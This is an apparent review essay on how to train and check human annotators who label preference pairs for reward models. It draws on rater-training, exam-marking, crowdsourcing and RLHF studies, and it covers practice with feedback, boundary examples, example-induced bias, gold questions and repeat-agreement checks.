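Wirz, Melchers and colleagues compared how training, team size and assessors' background affected the accuracy of ratings. They formed teams of different sizes from people who had rated candidates' presentations in a simulated job selection. Training had the strongest effect. A project that plans to buy a third or fourth label for every pair might therefore consider spending some of that money on training first, although job candidates' presentations are quite different from chatbot answers.

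The main weakness of this research is that it measures accuracy as closeness to reference ratings, which are the opinions of a few experts. If the experts are wrong, training passes their mistakes on to the raters. Many of the experiments also used students who watched a handful of videos and had no stake in the outcome.

### Which parts of the training matter

Trained raters have heard definitions, seen examples, practised and received feedback, and any of these could explain why they do better than untrained raters. The experiment in *Rater training* tested the effects of training content, practice ratings and feedback separately, using a more demanding control group than earlier studies had. Repeated practice made ratings more accurate, and feedback on the practice ratings increased the gain. The training content, which taught the standard, improved agreement between raters but made them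 no more accurate than the control group.

This result is a problem for anyone who relies on written guidelines, because it suggests that telling people about a standard can bring their ratings closer to one another without bringing them closer to the reference ratings. They may all learn the same terms and misunderstand them slightly in the same way, and only feedback on particular cases lets them discover the mistake. Röttger's participants agreed closely under detailed guidelines, but they had no such feedback.

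One experiment is not enough reason to drop the explanations, since feedback presumably works better when the learner understands the trainer's terms. Still, *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, reports a similar result. One of its control groups received figures on the accuracy of its ratings but no lecture, and there was evidence that this alone improved some kinds of accuracy. If a project has two hours to train each new annotator, the results favour a short explanation and a long practice session.

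Practice should also resemble the work. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, gave 144 students one of two forms. On one, they rated the quality of a manager's performance. On the other, they recorded how many times the manager had done each of 24 things. Some students learned what good and bad performance looked like, others memorised the list of behaviours and practised counting them, and a control group did an unrelated role-play exercise. Among students who rated quality, those trained to recognise good and bad performance were the most accurate, followed by those trained to count and then the control group. Among students who counted, only the counting training helped. Agreement was also higher when the training matched the form.

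For preference labels, this suggests that annotators should practise on pairs, with the same buttons and scale as in the real task. Practice in scoring single answers might not carry over well, since Dsouza and Kovatchev's students often reached different verdicts when they rated answers separately than when they compared them.

The material also has to be teachable. In the 1983 experiment, training raised accuracy on only three of the five qualities. Pulakos suspected that the descriptions of the other two were vaguer. A top score for developing the employee required visible actions, such as recommending a particular course, while a top score for building rapport required the manager to discuss problems in "a warm and supportive manner". People can disagree about how warm the same conversation is. Pulakos had already dropped two further qualities after a trial run, partly because trainees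 found their levels hard to tell apart, so the full set would probably have produced a weaker result. Training annotators to apply guidelines that require a "natural tone" is likely to be difficult for the same reason.

### Rater error training

Before frame-of-reference training, psychologists tried rater error training, which taught raters about typical rating errors and how to avoid them. One such error is halo, in which a good overall impression of a person raises their scores for every quality. Another is leniency, or scoring everybody too high. The trainer might write the group's ratings on a flip chart, point out signs of these errors and discuss how to prevent them.

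The training often removed the signs of error without improving the judgements. In Borman (1979), *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, training reduced halo significantly, though unevenly across the two jobs in the study, but didn't make ratings more accurate. This is partly because the signs are poor evidence of error. Some managers are good at everything, and a rater who gives them similar scores throughout is correct. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, a meta-analysis of ten studies with data on 1,096 people, found an average correlation of only 0.05 between measures of error and measures of accuracy, so the amount of halo in a rater's scores is almost no help in judging whether they are right.

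Pulakos compared the two kinds of training directly by assigning 108 students at random to one of four groups of 27. The table gives the average distance between their ratings and the reference ratings, for which lower is better, and the correlation between the two, for which higher is better. (The thesis averages the correlations on a transformed scale, so the table converts them back.)

| Training | Distance from reference ratings | Correlation with reference ratings |
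|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| Error training | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy training | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Both | 1.06 | 0.77 |

Accuracy training did best on both measures. Error training didn't significantly reduce the distance, but it raised the correlation. Pulakos wrote in the 1984 report that error training had "virtually no effect" on accuracy, which is a little too harsh given the higher correlation. The increase may have come from practice, because the error group rated the same two practice videos on the same form as the accuracy group. That would fit the later finding that practice alone helps.

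The last row shows that students who received both kinds of training had a lower correlation than those who received accuracy training alone. Several of them told Pulakos that they had deliberately spread out their ratings to "avoid the errors", when they would have preferred to give a manager similar scores. They may have been watching their own behaviour instead of the manager's. But the combined course also covered twice as much information in the same hour and a half, and Pulakos couldn't tell which explanation was right.

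### Telling annotators not to favour long answers

Many people who run preference projects worry that annotators favour long answers, and the natural remedy is a line in the guidelines telling them not to. That line is a small piece of rater error training, because it names a bias without teaching annotators to recognise when the extra length is useful. None of the experiments above involved preference labels or length, so applying their results to this instruction is an inference. It seems reasonable, because the warning encourages the same response that Pulakos's students described.

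Suppose that an annotator judges 100 pairs and that the longer answer is better in 60 of them. She chooses the longer answer in all 60 of those pairs and in 15 others, so 85 of her labels are correct. After her supervisor warns her about length, she becomes suspicious of long answers and switches 15 of those 75 choices, more or less at random. On average, 12 of the switches make a correct label wrong, and 3 correct a wrong one. She now chooses the longer answer 60 times, which is the right number, but only 76 of her labels are correct.

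A dashboard that tracked how often annotators chose the longer answer would show this as a complete success. The example assumes that she switches blindly. A careful annotator would do better, since the warning might prompt her to look again at the doubtful pairs, but the warning doesn't identify which pairs those are.

Frame-of-reference training would instead use examples. The trainer would show one pair in which the longer necklace answer adds something that could change the purchase, and another in which it only repeats itself. Annotators would then practise on a mixture of both kinds and learn which pairs they had misjudged. Such examples also carry risks, since annotators may copy their surface features, but they at least direct attention to the answers.

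### Essays and language tests

Exam boards have the longest practical experience of this kind of training. Before examiners mark real scripts, they typically study anchor papers, scripts that senior examiners have chosen to represent particular marks. They then mark practice scripts and attend a standardisation meeting, where they compare their marks with the agreed ones and argue about the differences. This procedure has all the main elements of frame-of-reference training, although it developed separately.

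Research on language tests suggests that training raters has limited effects. Weigle (1998), in *Using FACETS to Model Rater Training Effects*, studied eight experienced and eight new raters who marked essays for an English placement test at the University of California, Los Angeles, before and after training. The analysis measured each rater's severity separately from the rater's consistency and the quality of the essays. Before training, the new raters were more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the gap and made most raters more consistent with themselves, but significant differences in severity remained. Lumley and McNamara (1995), in *Rater Characteristics and Rater Bias*, studied a speaking test for health professionals and also found substantial differences in severity after training. A candidate's raw score therefore still depended on who had given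 it.

Medical education has had a similar experience. *Guidelines*, a set of recommendations on observing clinical skills, describes supervisors who watch the same patient encounter and rate it differently, whichever form they use. They notice different things and apply criteria picked up from their own practice. *Guidelines* favours training as a way to reduce these differences, not eliminate them.

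Preference annotation avoids part of this problem, because severity cancels out when annotators only choose the better answer. They can still be inconsistent, which Weigle found training could improve. Severity matters again when annotators record how much better an answer is, because one person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better". The differences between vendors in HelpSteer3-Preference could be an example. Training on the levels of the scale would then matter more than training on the choice itself, and the research on examiners suggests that it would help without making annotators interchangeable.

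### Comparative judgement

The best evidence against the need for elaborate training also comes from education. In comparative judgement, judges see two pupils' scripts and decide which is better, without giving marks and usually without a detailed marking scheme. Judges compare each script with several others, and a statistical model turns the results into a scale of quality. The model has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula behind many reward models.

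Pollitt (2012), in *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, argued that having judges compare scripts could replace ever more detailed marking schemes as a way to make marking reliable. Judges who were asked only to make a sound overall decision produced very reliable scales, with a reliability coefficient of 0.96 in a trial on children's writing. (A coefficient of 1 would mean that the scripts' positions contained no random error.) Conventional essay marking is rarely as reliable. Since the judges' task is nearly identical to a preference annotator's, the result suggests that developers could ask annotators a simple question and collect many comparisons instead of training them.

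But the figure is disputed. In the adaptive version of the method, software uses the results so far to pair scripts that seem close in quality. This is efficient, because comparing an excellent script with a dreadful one gives little new information. Bramley (2015), in *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, used simulations to show that adaptive pairing also inflates the reliability coefficient, which could be high even when the simulated judges chose at random.

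For example, suppose a coin decides every comparison among eight scripts. In the second and third rounds, the software pairs scripts with the same number of wins, so one script must finish with three wins and one with three losses. The top script has beaten opponents that had also been winning, so the model treats its lucky streak as strong evidence of quality. After the first round, the software stopped pairing it with the early losers, any of which might have beaten it and exposed the mistake.

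Bramley's criticism of the coefficient is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the judges were bad. A fairer test would choose the pairs without looking at earlier results, or compare the scale with one produced by a second group of judges repeating the exercise. Until someone has done that for a particular set of scripts, a figure such as 0.96 is best read as an upper limit on the judges' reliability.

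Even if the 0.96 is accurate, it is weaker evidence about preference labels than it seems, because it describes a scale built from many comparisons per script. If each judge picks the better of two scripts 70% of the time, a majority of 15 independent judges would be right about 95% of the time. MultiPref collected four labels per pair, and many projects collect fewer. Training a reward model also pools labels across thousands of pairs, so random errors partly cancel there too. Neither majority voting nor reward model training corrects an error that the judges share, such as a preference for neat handwriting.

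Pollitt's judges were also mostly teachers. They had received little instruction in the task, but they had spent years reading pupils' work and hearing colleagues discuss it, which is a slow and expensive form of the same training. The result is a good argument for giving experienced specialists a simple question and few rules, but a much weaker one for hiring people who have never assessed anything and giving them a page of guidelines to read.

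## Whether examples teach annotators or bias them

Most ways of instructing annotators use examples, from the graded samples in Anthropic's instructions to the anchor papers that examiners study. The argument for them is that some standards are hard to put into words. A guideline might be to accept a longer answer only if the extra text is useful, but annotators may not know what "useful" means until they have seen a pair where it is and another where it isn't.

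Every example has features besides the one the developer wants to illustrate, and annotators may learn the wrong lesson from them. In the photosynthesis example in NVIDIA's guidelines, the longer explanation wins partly because it gives additional facts. An annotator could conclude that relevant facts justify extra length, or simply that longer answers are better. An annotator who draws the second conclusion will mislabel pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Others who saw the same example may make the same mistake, so a majority vote might not remove the error.

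### Worked examples in education

Beginners usually learn more from studying worked solutions than from solving problems themselves, which psychologists call the worked example effect. The usual explanation is that beginners who attempt a problem focus mostly on finding any step that gets them closer to the answer, and have little attention left for noticing why the right steps work. In mathematics, the average benefit across 55 studies is about half a standard deviation.

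The advantage can reverse as learners gain experience, because experts have to read explanations they don't need. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* describes an experiment with extracts from Shakespeare. Novices learned better with a line-by-line modern translation and explanatory notes, while Shakespeare experts did better with the original text alone.

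This reversal could matter because many preference annotators are now specialists, but a software engineer who needs no explanation of the code may still be a beginner at applying the developer's priorities. The reversal may also be weaker in subjects without fixed procedures. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, by Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, cites research on legal reasoning in which worked examples helped both novices and advanced students, and judging two answers seems closer to reading a legal case than to solving an equation.

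### Five ways to train web searchers

In 2016, Doroudi and colleagues compared ways of training workers to answer hard web-search questions, which typically took several searches. They recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk and assigned 362 to 397 of them to each of five groups. Every group answered five test questions, and all but the untrained group did two training tasks first. Workers also wrote down the steps of each search.

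| Training | Mean accuracy | Finished all tasks | Training cost per worker | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 38% | $0 | 41 minutes |
| Solve two extra questions | 0.55 | 19% | $2.43 | 55 minutes |
| Solve two questions, then see expert solutions | 0.52 | 19% | $2.44 | 55 minutes |
| Read two expert solutions | 0.61 | 39% | $0.20 | 50 minutes |
| Check two solutions by other workers | 0.56 | 29% | $1.00 | 57 minutes |

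The accuracy and time results include only the people who finished, which makes some comparisons doubtful because two of the groups lost four-fifths of their members. The comparison between expert examples and no training is safer because almost the same share of people finished in both groups. Expert examples also produced the only gain in workers' mean accuracy that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. They did not do significantly better than having workers check other workers' solutions.

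The poor result for people who tried a question and then saw the solution is surprising, because research on rater training found that feedback on practice made raters more accurate. These workers may not have read the solutions carefully. The researchers paid them for solving the questions but not for reading the solutions, whereas people in the example group received ten cents per example and had to wait 30 seconds before moving on.

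Doroudi and colleagues suspect that the workers who tried first looked only for what they had got wrong. This group was the least likely to make the common mistake of answering only part of the question. On a question where that mistake was common, they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for untrained workers. On the one question where it didn't arise, they were right 26% of the time, compared with 43% for untrained workers. A developer who uses gold questions for training should therefore make sure annotators study the reasoning, perhaps by asking them how it differs from their own.

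Workers in the example group rated their training 4.08 out of 5 for helping them understand the task and 3.25 for improving their ability to search. The examples seem to have been most useful for showing what the researchers wanted, which is much of what a preference annotator needs to learn.

Workers also showed signs of copying the examples. The two expert solutions were 1,271 and 1,999 characters long, and workers who had read them wrote an average of 625 characters about each of their own searches, compared with 492 for untrained workers. They wrote more even though the researchers had told them that the examples were more thorough than necessary. Longer notes did no harm in this task, but in a preference project, an annotator who inferred that the developer valued thoroughness might start to favour long answers.

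The researchers could tell whether training had worked because every search question had a right answer. The necklace pair has no right answer until the developer chooses one. An annotator who picks the developer's answer after training might have understood the reasoning or might have given up her own view, and her label would be the same either way.

### Examples by other workers

Expert examples take time to write, so Doroudi and colleagues tested whether other workers' solutions could replace them. In the first experiment, people did better after checking longer solutions (the correlation was 0.46), and whether the solution was correct made no clear difference. Length probably indicated how fully the writer had described the search. The researchers left the longest solution out of this analysis because the people who checked it then did worst. Much of its length came from long web addresses.

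In a second experiment, one group checked a solution of under 800 characters and then one of at least 800. In the main comparison, this group and the group given expert examples each answered 59% of questions correctly, and a group that checked unfiltered solutions answered 57% correctly. According to the paper's abstract, training with solutions filtered by length can be even more effective than expert examples. This claim is based on 34 people who happened to check a medium-length solution followed by one of at least 1,000 characters, and who answered 69% correctly. The researchers picked out these people after collecting the data, so the result needs to be confirmed in another experiment.

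Doroudi, Kamar and Brunskill (2019), in *Not Everyone Writes Good Examples but Good Examples Can Come from Anywhere*, studied a task closer to preference labelling, in which workers wrote reviews comparing two similar products. Reading one or two randomly chosen reviews by other workers didn't significantly improve later work. Reading sufficiently good reviews did, at least on a closely related task, but some good reviews helped more than others. A project that collects written justifications, as NVIDIA did, therefore already has possible examples, but it would have to test which ones help.

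### Boundary cases

A boundary case is an item close to the line between two labels. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tested a way of finding such cases before annotation begins. Workers search for images that the instructions don't clearly cover and give each a short tag, such as "robot dog". The person running the project decides how to label some of these images and adds them to the instructions. Other workers then do the labelling.

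The researchers tried this with three questions about dogs. Each question had two possible meanings, and workers had to infer the intended one from the instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Boundary images | Tags only | Images and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
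| Dog: wolves and foxes count too | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Fake dog: animals that resemble dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Fake dog: toys, statues and the like | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Boundary images worked better than random examples in five of the six tasks. Workers also generalized from them to things the examples didn't include. In a task where wolves and foxes counted as dogs but toys didn't, seeing a robot dog labelled "no" helped workers reject stuffed toys, raising their accuracy on those images from 22% with random examples to 100%.

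But tags alone beat boundary images alone in all six tasks, which counts against the idea that examples convey what words can't. Workers labelled wolves and foxes correctly 44% of the time after seeing boundary images and 74% of the time after reading the tags. This suggests a reason for the difference: someone who sees a picture of a wolf marked "yes" may mistake it for a husky, whereas the word "wolf" makes clear which feature matters.

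These percentages could come from only 27 judgements per condition, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The categories were also easy to name, such as "wolf". Examples may be more valuable for qualities like "natural tone", which no short tag would explain as well.

The wording of the tags also depended on the examples, since workers wrote tags for particular images they had found. One worker submitted an image of a chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", which is a name for small breeds. Pradhan and colleagues had thought the phrase meant only children's toys. A preference project could likewise ask annotators to submit pairs that the guidelines don't settle, then decide each pair and add it to the guidelines with a short name for the point that decided it.

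### Examples matched to the item

Fixed examples mostly cover common cases, and annotators have to work out which one is relevant. In *DEXA*, Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020) used software to choose examples for each item. Annotators read sentences from medical texts and marked the words that described a trial's participants, treatments or outcomes. Beside each sentence, the software showed the three most similar sentences from 1,636 that experts had labelled.

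Annotators' average kappa with the experts was 0.68, compared with 0.40 for people who had only general instructions and a few fixed examples. But the second group's labels came from an earlier project with a different interface and 403 annotators rather than 26, so differences in the people or the interface could explain some of the gap. Annotators found at least one of the matched examples useful for about 73% of sentences, and agreed with the experts more often on those. The examples may not have caused the higher agreement, since sentences with close matches may also have been easier.

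The method would be harder to apply to preference labels. Software that matches by topic would find other questions about jewellery, but the annotator may need a pair, on any topic, in which the extra length is the issue. If the software found a near-copy of the item, she could copy its label. Agreement would then rise, but it would no longer show that annotators had reached the same judgement independently.

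### Choosing examples by algorithm

An algorithm can also choose a sequence of examples to correct the mistakes that learners are likely to make. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, assume that a learner follows one rule until an example contradicts it. She then switches to another rule at random, favouring rules that fit the examples so far. Each rule has a weight:

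weight of a rule = initial share of learners × 1/(1 + e^(αc)) for each example that contradicts it

Here c is how confidently the rule predicted the wrong label, and α is how strongly learners respond to contradictions. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability that a learner now follows that rule. At every step, the algorithm adds the example that removes the most weight from wrong rules, and rules that cause more mistakes count for more.

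Suppose 40% of annotators initially always choose the longer answer and 30% always choose the shorter one. The other 30% already follow the developer's rule, which is to choose the longer answer only when the extra text could change the buyer's decision. If the rule favors the longer answer half of the time, the average error rate is 0.70 × 0.50, or 35%.

Now suppose each example that contradicts a rule cuts that rule's weight to a tenth. The algorithm first picks a pair in which the shorter answer wins, because that contradicts the most common wrong rule, and the error rate falls to 27%. Another pair of the same kind would reduce it only to 25%, since neither pair contradicts the rule of always choosing the shorter answer. A pair in which the longer answer wins would reduce it to about 9%.

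Singla and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,600 Mechanical Turk workers, who learned to recognise butterflies, invented insects or an endangered woodpecker. Workers taught by the algorithm made significantly fewer mistakes on new images than untaught workers in all three tasks. The evidence that it worked better than randomly chosen examples was weaker, with p-values of 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers. The algorithm tended to start with easy examples and move on to harder ones, although it wasn't programmed to.

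To use this method, a developer has to know which wrong rules annotators follow. For the butterflies, the researchers had 60 workers label 160 images and inferred each person's rule from the labels. A preference project could do the same with its pilot labels. But the algorithm needs correct labels and counts any other answer as a mistake. A developer who wanted annotators' own judgement would be training them to ignore a genuine preference for detail.

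### How examples bias labels

Annotators can pick up a habit from examples even if every label is correct. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) asked workers whether products matched a shopper's search. The correct label was "not matching" for about 83% of the test items. In the training items, that share ranged from 8% to 84% across five groups of workers, who received an explanation whenever they made a mistake.

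Workers whose training included a larger share of "not matching" items identified more of the test items that were truly "not matching", with the rate rising from 70% at the lowest share to 83% at the highest. Based on the reported averages, they applied that label to roughly 64% of all test items after training with the lowest share and 75% after the highest. A very large change in the training mix moved the labels by about 11 percentage points, which suggests that the mix influenced workers but that they mostly judged the items themselves.

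Individual workers were most accurate, at 79%, when the training mix resembled the test items, but always answering "not matching" would score about 83%. Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, when "matching" and "not matching" were about equally common in training. The groups were small, with 17 to 37 people passing the training in each, and the share of off-topic items also varied. Even so, a balanced set seems safer for preference labels. If the shorter answer wins in eight of ten practice pairs, annotators may learn to expect it to win.

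Annotators can also copy the wording of examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets for which workers wrote questions after reading sample questions. On average, 73% of a dataset's sample questions shared one pattern, as did about 60% of the questions workers wrote. In one case, all three sample questions about the duration of events began with "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

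"How long" is a natural way to ask about duration, so the researchers also ran a small experiment with ten graduate students. The phrase appeared in 68% of the questions students wrote after seeing examples and 38% of those they wrote without any. For another task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but both differences are large.

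An annotator who writes questions can easily copy the form of an example, but one who chooses between two finished answers has much less to copy. The result therefore applies most directly to projects in which annotators write prompts or justifications. In a preference project, copying might appear first in the justifications, which the developer could search for phrases from the guidelines.

Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples and suggest giving each annotator a different random selection from a growing pool. For preference labels, this would also make annotators less likely to copy the same irrelevant feature, so more of their errors would cancel out.

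### Examples for the necklace question

A developer can make it harder to learn the wrong lesson by using pairs that differ only in length. Suppose that a user asks whether gold or silver is better for a necklace, and that this is the short answer in both pairs:

"Look at the jewellery she already wears. If most of it is silver, buy silver; if most of it is gold, buy gold."

Each longer answer repeats this and adds 18 words.

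| Added text | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Find out whether nickel irritates her skin, because some gold-plated necklaces contain it and sterling silver usually doesn't." | Longer answer is better | **Changes the decision.** A buyer who had settled on a gold-plated necklace might now choose silver. |
| "Both metals have been popular for centuries, and a necklace is a thoughtful present that suits many occasions." | Shorter answer is slightly better | **Padding.** The sentence is true, but it applies equally to both metals and doesn't help the buyer choose. |

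The two longer answers are the same length, but one wins and the other loses, so an annotator can't explain both labels by length alone. The short names in bold serve the same purpose as the tags in the dog experiment.

An annotator could still conclude that an answer with a health warning is always better. The developer should add pairs on other subjects, such as one about tents in which the useful addition is about weight and a health warning is irrelevant. The longer answer should appear first in half of the pairs. *Self-Improving Crowdsourcing* (Bragg, 2018) describes a tool that suggests test questions similar to the examples in a project's instructions. To check whether annotators have learned the reasoning behind the examples, the best test pairs would require the same reasoning but look quite different.

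Examples with a single label teach annotators the developer's standard. A developer who wants annotators' own preferences could instead show one pair of responses with two opposite labels, give an honest reason for each, and explain that both are acceptable.

### An experiment on preference labels

To test whether examples teach or bias annotators, a developer could randomly assign new annotators to four groups and give them all the same guidelines. The first group would get nothing else. The second would also get the named distinction between padding and text that changes the decision. The third would get the balanced pairs with reasons, and the fourth would get an equal number of pairs in which the shorter answer always won.

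Everyone would then judge new pairs on other subjects. The longer answer would add something useful in half of the pairs and only padding in the other half. People who hadn't seen the training examples should decide which additions were useful.

Suppose annotators with only the guidelines choose the longer answer in 75% of the useful pairs and 55% of the padded ones, a gap of 20 points. If the balanced examples teach the distinction, the gap should widen, perhaps to 55 points, with figures of 85% and 30%. If the one-sided examples merely make annotators suspicious of length, both figures should fall, perhaps to 55% and 35%, and the gap should stay at 20 points. Comparing annotators given the balanced examples with those given the named distinction would show whether examples add anything to a clear description.

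The test should also include pairs that differ only in tone, which the guidelines and reasons never mention. If the winning answers in the examples happened to be warmer and annotators who saw them began to favour warm answers, they would have learned a preference the developer didn't intend to teach.

Pradhan and colleagues compared examples with words, Le and colleagues varied the mix of labels, and Parmar and colleagues compared instructions with and without examples. None of these experiments used preference labels, so they can't show how much examples would teach or bias annotators who produce them. A project that already runs a pilot could measure this with little extra work by giving different annotators different versions of the guidelines.

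## Whether calibration lasts and carries over to new cases

Most experiments on teaching with examples tested people soon afterwards, on items much like the ones they had just studied. A preference project needs the training to last longer and carry over to less familiar prompts. Suppose an annotator finishes her training by matching the developer's labels on 90% of practice pairs, all about necklaces. She will produce the labels used to train the model later, perhaps after weeks without correction, and on prompts about tax law or tents. If her judgement has slipped by then, or if she learned only how to judge answers about necklaces, her practice score will overstate how often her labels match the ones the developer would give.

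Language-test examiners still differed in severity after training, which gives some reason to doubt that calibration lasts and carries over to new cases. Most of the other evidence comes from tasks simpler than judging answers.

### Teaching a rule in one game and testing it in another

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested directly whether a taught standard carries over. Their subjects judged paths in a grid game rather than text. A delivery van lost a point for each move on ordinary road, gained a point for each coin and earned 50 points for reaching its destination. Subjects learned the scoring by playing, then compared pairs of short paths that began in the same place.

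The researchers taught one of two rules:

- **Total reward.** Prefer the path that has earned more points so far.
- **Regret.** Prefer the path that falls less far short of perfect play. Regret is the best score possible from the start, minus the points earned on the path and the best score still possible from its end.

Suppose the best possible score from the start is 45. Path A picks up a coin and earns −2 points over three moves, but leaves the van where it can earn at most 42 more. Path B earns −3 and leaves the van where it can earn 48. Path A is better by total reward, −2 to −3, but path B is better by regret, because A leads to a score at least 45 − (−2 + 42) = 5 points below the best possible, while B can still reach 45.

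People in the trained groups learned to calculate the relevant quantity and saw a worked example. They then judged two sets of six practice pairs, with feedback and an explanation after each pair. Finally, they judged 50 pairs on a new map without feedback. Each group had ten people. The control group learned only the game.

Each rule, total reward and regret, predicted the choices of people trained in it significantly better than it predicted the control group's choices. But the groups also answered different final questions. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while people trained in total reward answered which path had the highest score so far, so some of the effect may come from the reminder in the question. People trained in total reward rated their agreement with the rule only 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. They could evidently apply a standard without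 fully agreeing with it, which is what a developer with its own standard needs from annotators.

Practice scores did not predict who would apply the rule well later. Everyone trained in total reward followed it equally often in the last six practice pairs, so scores on those pairs did not distinguish between people. For regret, the correlation between following the rule in practice and in the real task was −0.14, but ten people are too few to conclude much from that.

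In a second experiment, new groups had the same training and then judged paths in a different game, with a spaceship and different scores. The training in total reward carried over to the new game, but the training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and these people had to learn a second game as well. The regret group did feel less able to apply its rule and found it harder to focus, but it rated the difficulty of focusing only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant "very difficult". The researchers also suggest that untrained people already leaned towards regret, so training had less to add.

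Everyone judged the second game straight after learning it, so the experiment tested whether training carries over but not whether it lasts.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained reward functions on the labels and measured how often these led to near-perfect play. In the first game, the regret group's labels did better than the control group's, but the total-reward group's labels did worse, even though its members had followed their rule closely. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of working out rewards from total scores. In the second game, both kinds of training led to better reward functions, even though the regret training had no measurable effect on people's choices. In their conclusion, the researchers credit all the training with better reward functions, which overlooks the total-reward group's worse result in the first game.

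Changing only the question had a smaller effect. In the first test, with nine people in each group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards total reward. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly change how well choices fitted regret, though both questions led to better reward functions. The researchers had excluded 33 of the 60 participants in this test, mostly to make sure that the rest understood the game. In a version of the game with random tunnels, they reused the decision-making question and added "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage a third rule, based on where the van ends up as well as the points earned. Neither question significantly moved people towards its intended rule, but the new one significantly moved them towards regret. Rewording a question takes little work, but its effect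 is hard to predict without a pilot.

### Gold questions before and during the work

Developers can use gold questions, which have reference labels, to test annotators or teach them. They score annotators on hidden gold questions, which look like any other item. With visible ones, annotators see the reference label after answering. Developers can use either kind before or during the real work. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends training with gold questions for objective tasks because annotators get feedback quickly, but warns that preparing enough varied items to represent the real data takes a long time.

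*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) provides some of the best evidence on whether feedback needs to continue. Workers drew boxes around the faces in photographs. Their score was the area shared by their box and the correct one, as a percentage of the total area the two boxes covered, and a missed face scored zero.

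| Visible gold questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.7 |
| Only at the start | 75.5 |
| One for every four ordinary items | 75.5 |
| Frequent at first, then rarer | 75.7 |
| Frequent at first, then rarer, with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 |

Visible gold questions given only at the start raised average quality as much as regularly spaced ones did, but the benefit didn't last. Quality fell as people did more work, as it did without gold questions. It held steady when gold questions kept appearing. A schedule that began with many gold questions and then thinned out also kept quality steady, with about 11 in the first 100 items compared with 20 for the regular schedule.

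Some of that steadiness may be due to which workers stayed, since many left after a few items when they met visible gold questions. The best version's gain of nearly four points is also hard to attribute to any one feature, because that version displayed each worker's accuracy, paid bonuses for good work, gave extra gold questions after a poor answer and blocked people who repeatedly failed. In a separate comparison, offering a bonus did no better than warning people that they could lose future tasks for poor work.

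Many preference pairs have no certain answer, unlike the outline of a face. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend gold questions that have a clear answer and look like ordinary items. As candidates, they pick the pairs for which a reward model's predictions are most certain.

In one study, 90 people each judged which of two answers was safer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions. For half of the people, these contained an obvious instruction, such as to select the second response. For the other half, they looked normal. Everyone could earn a bonus for getting both right. People who passed the normal-looking questions were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, and those who failed were right on 81.1%. With the obvious instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Normal-looking questions therefore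 seem somewhat better at identifying careful annotators, though the difference could easily be chance in a study this small.

The study doesn't show that gold questions or bonuses made anyone more careful, because every group had both. It also can't show whether annotators had learned a standard, because the researchers chose all nine pairs for having a fairly clear answer, and an attentive reader can get such pairs right without understanding the guidelines. An annotator could pass every test of this kind and still misjudge the necklace pair. To test whether annotators have learned its standard, a developer also needs gold questions close to the boundary, with reference labels that several people have checked.

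### Checking annotators against experts or themselves

An expert can also inspect a sample of each annotator's ordinary labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by most of the same team, calculates how many labels this would take. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal inspector would need roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell careful work from careless work with reasonable confidence, because many of the pairs are so close that careful people often disagree about them.

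The team proposes giving annotators some items twice and counting how often they repeat their choice. Its model assumes that an annotator judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin for the rest:

agreement with an expert = (1 + cη) / 2

agreement with herself = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

Here c measures how strongly the annotator and the expert lean the same way, and δ is the share of carefully judged items on which the annotator's second answer is no better than a guess. Suppose both would choose the better answer 70% of the time on a typical pair, so c is 0.16. An annotator who is always careful then agrees with the expert on 58% of items, and one who is careful four-fifths of the time agrees on 56.4%. If δ is 0.2, the same two annotators agree with themselves on 90% and 82% of items, a difference that is much easier to detect.

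The advantage depends on careful people repeating themselves, and they may do so less often than the team assumes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. Even if they judged every item carefully, δ would have to be 0.64. An annotator who was careful four-fifths of the time would then score 64.4% instead of 68%, so the difference shrinks from 8 points to under 4. (The estimate is rough, because the study allowed ties and the model doesn't.)

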